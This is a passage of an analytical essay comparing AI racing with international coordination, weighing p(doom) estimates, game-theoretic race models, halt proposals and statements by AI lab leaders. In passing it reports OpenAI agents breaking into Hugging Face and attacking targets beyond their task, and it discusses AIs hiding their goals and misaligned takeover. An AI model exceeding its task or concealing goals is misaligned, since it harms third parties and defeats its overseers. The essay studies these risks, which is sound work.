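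The reader also objected that racing is very bad for safety, so a Chinese project under no pressure should be safer than an American one in a race. niplav instead puts the risk of misalignment at 15% for the Chinese project and 10% for the American one. With the other inputs unchanged, lowering the 15% to about 11% is enough to make dropping out of the race the better choice.

niplav's reply was more damaging to the conclusion than the objection. The inputs were meant to represent a typical reader. niplav's own p(doom) was about 60%, mostly from race scenarios, and about 45% if there was no race. That is a paired estimate, with a gap of 15 points and an odds ratio of roughly 1.8. niplav thought techniques such as monitoring a model's written reasoning would remove some of the risk, which leaves worlds in which alignment is so hard that the obvious methods don't work.

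If the risk is 60% in a race and 45% if the US drops out, racing is worth about 0.35 and dropping out about 0.47. Dropping out would be worth more even if the US were certain to win the race. niplav didn't say what kind of "no race" the 45% referred to, and if it was a treaty, the risk if the US drops out should be higher. But on these figures, the person who built the model seems to hold beliefs that reverse its result.

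Another commenter pointed out that niplav had argued that alignment "is not very elastic to human effort", yet put the risk at 10% for a race and 2% for a multinational project, which differs mainly in having more time and care. niplav conceded that this difference in risk was quite elastic.

Others complained that niplav had left out game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries prefer a world in which everyone goes slowly, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off. Comparing racing with not racing while holding the rival's behaviour fixed, as niplav does, always leads to this outcome. Repeated dealings can change the result because each side can reward or punish the other's last move, though commenters disagreed about how much repetition is needed.

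### A rival calculation

The same reader had also built a model, and had to "really contort" the inputs to make racing look good. The same model appears to have come up in a separate forum discussion, where its author said that racing destroys about half the expected value of the future. According to a critic there, the inputs were that racing raises the chance that the US wins from 70% to 75% and lowers the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 25%.

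The result is hard to reverse because, on those figures, racing halves the chance of a good outcome and makes an American win only five points more likely. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and an aligned American-led future scores 1, an aligned Chinese-led future would have to score about −1.9, much worse than extinction, for racing to break even.

| | niplav | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the US wins if it races | about 53% | 75% |
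| Chance the US wins if it doesn't race | 0% | 70% |
| Average risk in a race | about 15% | 75% |
| Average risk without a race | 15% | 50% |

"Not racing" therefore means different things in the two models. In niplav's model the US gives up, and in the other it slows down slightly. The critic made this point too, arguing that a US that paused indefinitely would surely have less than a 70% chance of winning. The author replied that racing and pausing are two ends of one scale, so evidence against moving one way is evidence for moving the other. That seems right for small changes of speed, but not for an indefinite pause, which could let a less careful rival take the lead.

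The critic also thought the model was far too simple. The model's author, who had spent less than an hour on it, responded by asking people who want a safety-minded company to stay at the front for three estimates: how likely it is that AI can help align its successors, how much one company's pause would raise the chance of a global one, and how likely the next company is to try to align its AI properly. Those estimates would at least make it possible to calculate whether staying in front is the safer plan.

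### Working out how careful the racers will be

Both of these models take the effect of racing on safety as an input. Game theory offers a way to derive it by assuming that each developer chooses how careful to be, knowing that its rivals are doing the same. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team hates losing. It ranges from 0, where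 a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, whereas staying behind would give it (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

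The leader therefore keeps its safety level no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win, so the race does no harm. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's setup, a single team with no rivals would also choose full safety, so all of the risk comes from competition. The model can't represent the view that alignment may fail even without a race.

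More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the leader and the runner-up, and so more risk. Knowledge has a less obvious effect. As an illustration, suppose that capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.9 and that enmity is 1. The average chance of disaster is then:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Every team knows all the capabilities | 70% | 85% |
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 55% | 82% |

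Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the same directions more generally, and described the effect of information as surprising. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety to give up to win. A team that knows nothing has less reason to cut corners, because it might have won without doing so or might lose anyway.

This result does not necessarily count against the openness in *AI 2040*, where companies publish nearly all their research. The teams in the 2013 model can see each other's capabilities but have no way to agree on a safety level. A verified slowdown would include such an agreement, so information about rivals could help each side check that the other was keeping to it.

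Nobody knows the real value of e, or how many data centres or months a capability gap of 0.2 would correspond to. The model supports claims such as "a bigger lead makes the race safer, other things equal", but not a claim that the risk is 70%, because that figure follows from choosing the values 0.9 and 1.

### Putting numbers on the game

In a draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) tried to go further by combining the 2013 race model with an economic model and estimating its parameters. Currie measures AI development in units of "AI use", each of which adds about 10% to people's consumption and about 1% to the risk of extinction. A social planner, the economists' term for someone choosing on everyone's behalf, would keep using AI until the next gain in wealth was no longer worth the danger. The planner eventually stops because people value their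 lives more, relative to extra consumption, as they get wealthier.

If a is the number of units of AI use, the chance of survival is e^(−0.01a), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The planner stops at a = 40, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67%. So even with no race, the planner accepts a 33% chance of extinction, because the model gives AI such large benefits and counts extinction as the loss of people's own future consumption.

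In the race between a leader and a follower, the loser gets 70% of the winner's consumption. Currie based the 70% loosely on Japan, whose income per person had reached about 77% of America's by 1980, after its defeat in the Second World War. If the follower needed two more units of AI use to overtake the leader, it would be risking an extra 2% chance of extinction for roughly 30% more consumption. People who valued a year of life at less than 15 years of consumption would accept that risk, and the current American figure is about six. To deter the follower, the leader has to keep using AI until everyone is rich enough to refuse the risk.

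How far it must go depends on its head start:

| Head start, in units of AI use | Extinction risk in the race | Extinction risk with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 1.8 | 75% | 33% |
| 3 | 45% | 33% |
| 3.6 or more | 33% | 33% |

Currie works through an example with a head start of 1.8. The draft prints the survival chances as 0.25% and 0.67%, but its formula gives 25% and 67%. The corresponding risks, 75% and 33%, are close to Lifland's 75% and 28%, but this similarity is not evidence for either pair. Currie writes that the head start has no clear real-world meaning in this version of the model, and varies it to see how the results change. Doubling it to 3.6 eliminates the effect of racing.

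The thesis has two odd implications. More dangerous AI can lead to a safer outcome because the racers become more cautious, but only if they know about the danger. Faster economic growth also makes them race less, because everyone expects to be rich. Currie doubts that fear of losing new wealth is what would hold countries back, and expects the growing danger of each further step to matter more in reality.

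A more detailed version lets each team divide its spending between safety and capabilities, with the leader moving first. Currie calibrated some of the inputs, estimating the capability gap from America's advantage in computing power and the difficulty of building AI from current trends. Others are judgements, such as the 90% baseline risk with no safety work and the assumption that safety work can remove at most nine-tenths of it, which means the risk never falls below 9%.

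The race brings AI sooner and with more risk than the planner would choose. The leader can deter its rival by moving faster, but also by spending more on safety, because losing to a careful winner is less frightening. Currie thinks China might accept losing to a careful US. However, the thesis assumes that both teams hold the same beliefs about the danger and face no uncertainty about it, whereas even *AI 2040*'s six authors disagree widely about the risk in a race.

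### What the arithmetic can settle

One commenter thought niplav's normal distributions and chosen parameters gave a false impression of precision, and suggested stating only which futures one prefers. niplav replied that to choose an action, one also needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each future. This is a good reason to write the numbers down, and doing so also let readers notice that niplav's result depends on the US having no chance of winning unless it races.

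Models can sometimes settle a dispute as well as clarify it. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long argument over what to do with old oil platforms off California, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after analysts built a model. The paper aims to do something similar for AI with an interactive version of an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Users estimate the probability of each step, from whether people can build power-seeking AI to whether it permanently disempowers humanity, and the software multiplies these probabilities. Specialists' estimates gave a median risk of about 9%, and their spread suggested that about a tenth of such experts would put the risk above 17%.

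That model doesn't compare a race with coordination. To do so, users would have to estimate each step twice, once for each case. They might think, for instance, that racing makes companies more likely to deploy a misaligned system but doesn't affect whether such a system is possible. This would show which steps people think a treaty affects. It wouldn't make them agree, since the authors report that one expert may say 15% where another says 80% for the same step. Unlike the engineers who could inspect the oil platforms, these experts can't inspect what they are estimating.

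People can also adjust a model until it gives the answer they already believe. The essay *where i am donating in 2024* is unusually open about this. In its rough calculation, donations to AI policy do about three times as much good as donations to alignment research. That ratio rises above 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic inputs and falls below 1 if alignment has about an even chance of being solved without government help. The author decided to donate to policy before building the model, and would have changed the model if it had produced a different answer. Only if no reasonable inputs supported policy would the author have dropped the belief that it was the better choice.

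## Why do some people see little difference between racing and coordinating?

Lifland thinks a verified slowdown would lower the risk of a misaligned takeover by 47 percentage points. Some people who read the same scenario think a slowdown would barely change the risk. A few of them expect misaligned AI to win even if the US and China make a deal, and others expect humans to stay in control without one.

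### Expecting disaster either way

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues quote its central claim, that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. This implies a probability of extinction near 100% if someone builds superintelligence with similar techniques. A ten-year slowdown is meant to change the techniques, so the claim alone doesn't imply that a slowdown is useless.

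In July 2026 comments that thezvi quotes, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But he suspects that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with modern methods, and his main doubt about the plan is that people would push on when they should back off. He thinks Plan A might still produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S, the global halt, "which I think has a shot". He put no percentage on either plan, but on this view a slowdown is worth attempting mainly because it might lead to a halt.

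Plan A also relies on AIs to do most of the alignment research, and Scher and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that AIs could do it. First, early human-level AIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones, which would have a better chance, are more dangerous to build. Second, the AIs must either want to help or do useful work despite not wanting to. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely on their face, and that developers would struggle to tell whether they had achieved either.

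A commenter on *AI 2040* sees only a small gap for a different reason. This person expects that even if Plan A avoids extinction, it will almost always end in permanent disempowerment, with humans getting "breadcrumbs" of the reachable universe. Someone with that view would give similar risk estimates for a race and a slowdown if asked about disempowerment, but perhaps very different ones if asked about extinction.

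### The case for a halt

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so their case doesn't depend on doom being nearly certain. They point out that governments already impose strict controls on risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those from nuclear power. They want a halt that could last decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. So even at MIRI, some people think a few extra years might help.

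Their plan differs from Plan A most sharply on research. Under *AI 2040*, companies publish nearly everything they learn. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms undermine any limit on chips. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

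They also want to stop early, because once a dangerous AI exists, inspectors have to control what people do with it as well as what they train, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. The halt would end when alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect a few years to be enough to solve alignment. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he hoped for something like enhancing human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve it. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thought genetic methods for producing more intelligent children were likely to work within a couple of decades. Those children would then have to grow up, so a halt that relied on them would need to last perhaps 40 years.

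### Would a halt hold?

*AI 2040* is sympathetic to a halt but doesn't recommend one, arguing that it would be unstable and hard to win support for. According to Axios, it holds that people can only delay superintelligence, not prevent it.

Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that an international deal to slow or pause AI would either dissolve or stop working well within five years, with the two outcomes about equally likely. He says the error bars are large. If the yearly risk stayed constant, which he doesn't claim, a deal would have a 36–42% chance of still working well after ten years and only a 5–8% chance after 30. A halt that waits for a smarter generation would then look very unlikely to succeed.

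This is also why he prefers to keep developing AI under Plan A. If a deal collapses after three years, Plan A will have produced a lot of alignment research using its improved AIs, while a halt will have gained time but much less useful work. He suspects better AIs would also help stabilise a deal, for example by inventing better ways to check compliance, though he isn't confident. If the risk of decline were very low, he would rate the two plans about equal, and might prefer the halt.

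Supporters of a halt reply that it would be easier to maintain than Plan A. "Don't train new AI until there's very strong consensus" is a simple rule, while Plan A requires regulators to keep judging which systems are safe, for years and across dozens of companies. Supporters cite human cloning as a technology that the world has largely agreed to leave alone. Lifland agrees that a halt would be harder to mess up at the start. But I doubt the cloning comparison applies to AI, because nobody expected cloning to double the size of the economy.

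Other readers suggested that the halt include destroying chip factories and their equipment. Scher and colleagues note that without existing chips and factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to intervene. Someone replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter little under Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but could give its owner a decisive advantage if all other chips had been destroyed.

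### Expecting no disaster either way

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found Plan A so implausible that he didn't know where to start. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who don't. If very capable AI would still be too limited to overpower humanity, it matters much less who builds it first or how quickly.

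Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that there will be runaway AI progress. He argues that AI research has steeply diminishing returns, and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AIs inclined to do harm. A simplified model shows why the returns matter. In this model, each doubling of research effort produces r doublings in the efficiency of AI software, and more efficient software means proportionally more AI researchers. If r is 0.5, one doubling of effort leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, then an eighth, and growth levels off at two doublings in total. If r is above 1, each round is bigger than the last. Thezvi replies that the takeoff in *AI 2040* doesn't depend on software alone, because AIs also help build chips and robots.

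Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts, thinks a takeoff could be sharp but doesn't expect it to be. He points out that AI's test scores have risen much faster than its effects on the world. Someone shown today's scores 10 or 20 years ago would probably have predicted a transformed society. He suspects that many clever AIs may not produce rapid progress, much as many clever psychologists have not produced a robust science of the mind. In his median scenario, control over AI becomes about as important in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese military is today.

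Ngo also doubts that there would be a race without a deal. He expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious anyway. If so, the gap is small because AI development would be fairly slow even without a deal. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than he forecast, and that using AI to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, probably the most important one.

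Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, thinks the market will make AI safe. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so companies have a reason to make it controllable, and he notes that alignment has improved alongside capability so far. That argument is weakest for the failures that worry Kokotajlo most, because customers can't reject an AI for goals it is successfully hiding. Tabarrok also asks what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 about the safety of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model from 2026. Larsen replied that Plan A would scale quickly to AIs as capable as top experts and pause only then, so Tabarrok's example is a stronger objection to an early halt than to Plan A.

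Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, would rather proceed by trial and error than commit to a plan that "bakes in too much". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that he has the proposal backwards.

### Numbers from the sceptics

Lee, Naam and Tabarrok didn't attach a probability of catastrophe to these objections. The superforecasters' estimates of under 1% are the nearest thing to a number for their view. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, has given a more recent estimate, but for a different event. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50%.

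Those figures can still show how a disagreement about the technology shrinks the gap. If racing is dangerous only when such an explosion happens, then:

gap between race and slowdown = P(explosion) × gap if there is an explosion

Applying Lifland's 47 points to both men gives a gap of about 9 points for Erdil and at least 24 for Kokotajlo. Neither has endorsed this calculation, and it leaves out explosions after 2029. But it shows that someone can accept everything *AI 2040* claims about racing and still see a fairly small gap because they doubt that the dangerous technology is near. The writer Andy Masley holds a version of this position. He is agnostic about the scenario's assumptions but was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in what followed from them.

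In April 2025, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu told Patel they thought artificial general intelligence was about three decades away. Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% isn't huge, and that a serious plan is needed in either case. But they disagreed about how well very powerful AIs would treat people, and about whether it's reassuring that current AIs mostly seem nice.

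Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know which side is right. He would oppose Plan A if he were confident that AI was a "normal technology", and lean towards it if he were confident of superintelligence by 2030. He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an engineered super-pandemic, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Sceptics should accept because they expect the triggers never to occur. Thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored many supposed red lines before.

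### How a slowdown could add risk

Under Plan A, the world pauses AI software just before an intelligence explosion but keeps building chips. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, considers what would happen if the deal then broke down. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also start using all the algorithms that companies had published but regulators had banned.

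Davidson points out that this matters much less to a pessimist. If a race is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. Lifland's estimate for outright dissolution of the deal within five years is close to 20%. If the deal has a 20% chance of collapsing, a faster restart adds at most 20% of the original race's chance of survival to the total risk, compared with restarting at the old speed.

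| Risk in an ordinary race | Most that a faster restart could add |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 points |
| 75% | 5 points |
| 10% | 18 points |

For the person in the bottom row, a slowdown could do more harm than good. Even if it removed all risk whenever the deal held, it would be worse than racing if the restarted race had more than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Worry about stockpiled chips can therefore matter little to Soares but be enough to turn an optimist against a slowdown.

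Like Rodriguez, Davidson doubts that the US and China would destroy each other's new data centres if the deal broke down. In nuclear deterrence, each country holds back because the other would retaliate. Under Plan A, a country that caught its rival cheating would have to attack, knowing it would lose its own data centres in return. China's computing power would also fall from a little over half of America's, its 2040 level under the deal, to only a tenth, because each side would be left with just its stored chips. Davidson suggests that reliable AIs could carry out the attack without human approval, which would overcome leaders' reluctance to attack but require a lot of trust in the AIs. He is sympathetic to Plan A overall, and thinks it reduces takeover risk much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

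Hidden projects seem a slower danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that the 1.5% of chips inspectors might miss would take more than a decade to yield a decisive advantage. Its own rule about chips and speed gives a rough check on that estimate. A project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would be about 19 times slower than one with all of it, so an intelligence explosion that took one year with all the chips would take 19. But no single company has all the chips, and the hidden project would be only about six times slower than a company with a fifth of them. Scher and colleagues admit that it's hard to predict how well inspections would work. They imagine leaders having to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

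Developers could also lose control of the pace through theft. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that companies should pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a system midway through an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Plan A would have companies publish those research secrets, which is safe only while the deal holds.

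Delay also leaves more time for other disasters. Scott Alexander, writing for Astral Codex Ten, lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers that aligned AI might help prevent, and thinks they justify limiting a delay to decades rather than centuries. Naam's main fear is political, and he calls the plan's controls on computing "a recipe for authoritarianism". Scher and colleagues accept that their own agreement carries some of this risk, but think the current path is worse because it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of one to ten people.

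### Whether the estimates include these failures

Lifland's 28% risk estimate for Plan A includes cases where the deal collapses, and his other figures suggest that these could account for much of it. If 19% of deals dissolve within five years, about 22% would dissolve within the six years that Plan A takes to reach AI capable of takeover. If the race that followed were as dangerous as his Plan D, at 75%, those cases would contribute about 17 of the 28 points. The risk when the deal holds would then be about 14%. This probably overstates the role of collapse, since Lifland thinks a few years of Plan A would leave the world better prepared than no deal.

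Kokotajlo's 15% is harder to interpret. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who wrote up his interview for 80,000 Hours, give it as the chance of total catastrophe "even conditional on Plan A". That condition could mean that the two countries' deal lasts or only that they sign it. niplav's 2% is for a multinational project that finishes its work, so it excludes the risk that the project collapses.

Greenblatt's 7% estimate from 2025 is also for cooperation that lasts about ten years. Adding a 22% chance that the deal dissolves and the world returns to a race, where he puts the risk at 45%, would raise his estimate to about 15%. That is much closer to 19%, the bottom of the range in *AI 2040*. The chance of a collapsed deal may therefore explain most of the apparent conflict between his two sets of figures.

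## What do the figures given by AI company leaders and senior scientists say about the race?

The best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe come from people who build AI or used to, including Amodei, Hinton, Elon Musk and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Each gave an overall estimate, without separate figures for a race and for coordination. The main clues to how much they think the risk differs between the two are what they have said about racing and how far their companies have been willing to slow down.

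### The figures and their wording

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 2025 |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None | Earlier |
| Musk | Up to 20% | Extinction or "doom", depending on the report | None | Undated |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None | August 2026 |
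| Hubinger | More than 10% | "AI could kill all humans" | Within a decade | September 2026 |

Amodei gave Axios the 25% figure in 2025, according to its article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Musk's figure is the hardest to trace. Axios reports "as high as 20%" and Scribner reports "around 20%", and neither quotes him. The wording matters because someone whose guesses go as high as 20% might give 10% if asked for one number.

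Only Hubinger's estimate, which he posted on X, has both a clear outcome and a deadline. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at "more than 10%". That is a lower bound, so he could believe the chance is 11% or 60%. His estimate is arguably more alarming than Amodei's 25%, which isn't limited to extinction or to ten years. The two estimates are compatible, and someone who accepted both 25% and 10% would think that about two in five of the really bad outcomes kill everyone within ten years. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger's next remark, that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

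Hinton gave his range of 10–20% on CNN and calls such numbers a gut feeling. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any figure is a wild guess, but he told his followers that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These doubts may be one reason why well-known scientists so rarely give separate estimates for racing and coordination, since a person who regards 10–20% as a gut feeling has little reason to break it down further.

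Christiano's figure of 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can is the closest to one of the two estimates needed to compare racing with coordination. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and that most people could die as a result. This statement is about how good alignment is when superintelligence arrives, regardless of how fast people got there.

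### Splitting 25% after the fact

A headline estimate is a weighted average of the risks with and without coordination, and anyone who knows only the average can choose the parts almost freely. Suppose a race and coordination are equally likely. Then 25% could come from 45% in a race and 5% with coordination, because 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 5 = 25. If coordination has only a 10% chance, 25% could come from about 26% in a race and 20% with coordination. Each of the four people in this table would say "25%" if asked for one number:

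| Chance of coordination | Risk with coordination | Risk in a race | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 40 points | 15.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 points | 1 |
| 10% | 5% | 27% | 22 points | 7.1 |
| 10% | 20% | 26% | 6 points | 1.4 |

Someone whose headline estimate is 25%, and who thinks coordination is 10% likely and no more dangerous than a race, must put the risk in a race between 25% and 28%. The top of that range is 25% divided by 0.9, which assumes that coordination removes all the risk. So for a person who expects a race, the headline estimate is nearly the same as their estimate for a race. Their estimate for coordination could still be anything from 0 to 25%.

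This allows a rough comparison between Amodei and Lifland, who puts the risk of a misaligned takeover in a race at 75%. If Amodei also had 75% in mind for a race, his overall figure of 25% would mean he thought coordination was at least two-thirds likely, even if it removed all the risk. That seems implausible for someone who treats agreement with authoritarian governments as something to attempt "to the extent this is possible". In 2025 he was probably much less worried about a race than Lifland was a year later, although his 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than a takeover.

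### An extra year or two

Amodei's clearest statement about the effect of slowing down is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks that if developers gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it to advance alignment, they "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He doesn't say by how much. Halving a 25% risk would lower it by about 12 percentage points, and cutting it by four-fifths would lower it by 20. An extra year or two is also roughly the difference between Plan D and Plan B in *AI 2040*, and Lifland's estimate falls from 75% under Plan D to 50% under Plan B.

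Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace. Since the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up the development of the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but a milder one than the misalignment catastrophes most p(doom) figures cover, so those figures leave out some of the risk he wants to reduce.

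Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to researching human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On this view, the difference in risk between racing and slowing down was close to zero in 2023 but is large now, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Tabarrok raised a similar objection to early pauses, but Amodei thinks slowing down would be useful now.

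In a follow-up two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The right choices, he writes, can make the risks "very small". This is a good argument against headline estimates, including his own. It also suggests that he would give a low figure for the careful case, perhaps a few per cent. But the right choices include safeguards, testing and laws as well as a slower pace, so a pair of estimates based on these remarks would mix the effect of pace with that of other precautions, just as Greenblatt's Plans A and E mix time with effort.

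Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He calls this view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". If Soares is right that present methods can't safely produce superintelligence, two more years of more careful work on those methods wouldn't reduce the risk much. The size of Amodei's gap therefore depends on how hard he thinks alignment is, as it did for the forecasters.

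### What they would agree to

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They may need government help to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the US and its allies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies.

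Musk replied on X that "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) describes the three as calling for a "global slowdown". This slightly overstates the proposal, since only the last of Amodei's steps is global and he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

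*P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026), a sceptical reply to Amodei's essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher, quotes Amodei's warning that if America held back and China defected, the result could be Chinese dominance. Amodei therefore says any agreement must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough for the US to survive a betrayal. 黄 (2026), in *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, contrasts Amodei, who wants the US to keep and widen its lead so that it has room to slow down, with Altman, who stresses common safety rules between the two countries. If each man did give a risk estimate for "coordination", Amodei might be thinking mostly of a cartel of democracies and Altman of something closer to a treaty.

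On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. The proposal has no fixed delay; the limits would rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer could pass each one only by showing adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common metric. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better.

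Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without those details, nobody could estimate the risk under their version of coordination. A limit would remove most of the risk if it were set just below the danger point, but none if it were set just above. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that continuing to build smarter AI is "imperative".

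They do write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. That compares two certain outcomes, but in practice a developer faces a chance of losing control, and the statement doesn't specify how high that chance would have to be for OpenAI to stop. Amodei's statement also lacks a threshold. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but a person can put the risk at 25% without believing that.

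Someone can also support a slowdown without thinking it would reduce risk by much. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so he sees a delay of a year or two as a real loss. But someone who gives a lot of weight to human survival might accept that loss to reduce the risk by two percentage points. The public agreement of three rivals therefore shows little more than that they think slower is safer.

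### Fearing the race and running in it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hubinger gave his estimate in a reply that began by agreeing with Coxon. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Coxon's explanation that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". According to Coxon, they believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves.

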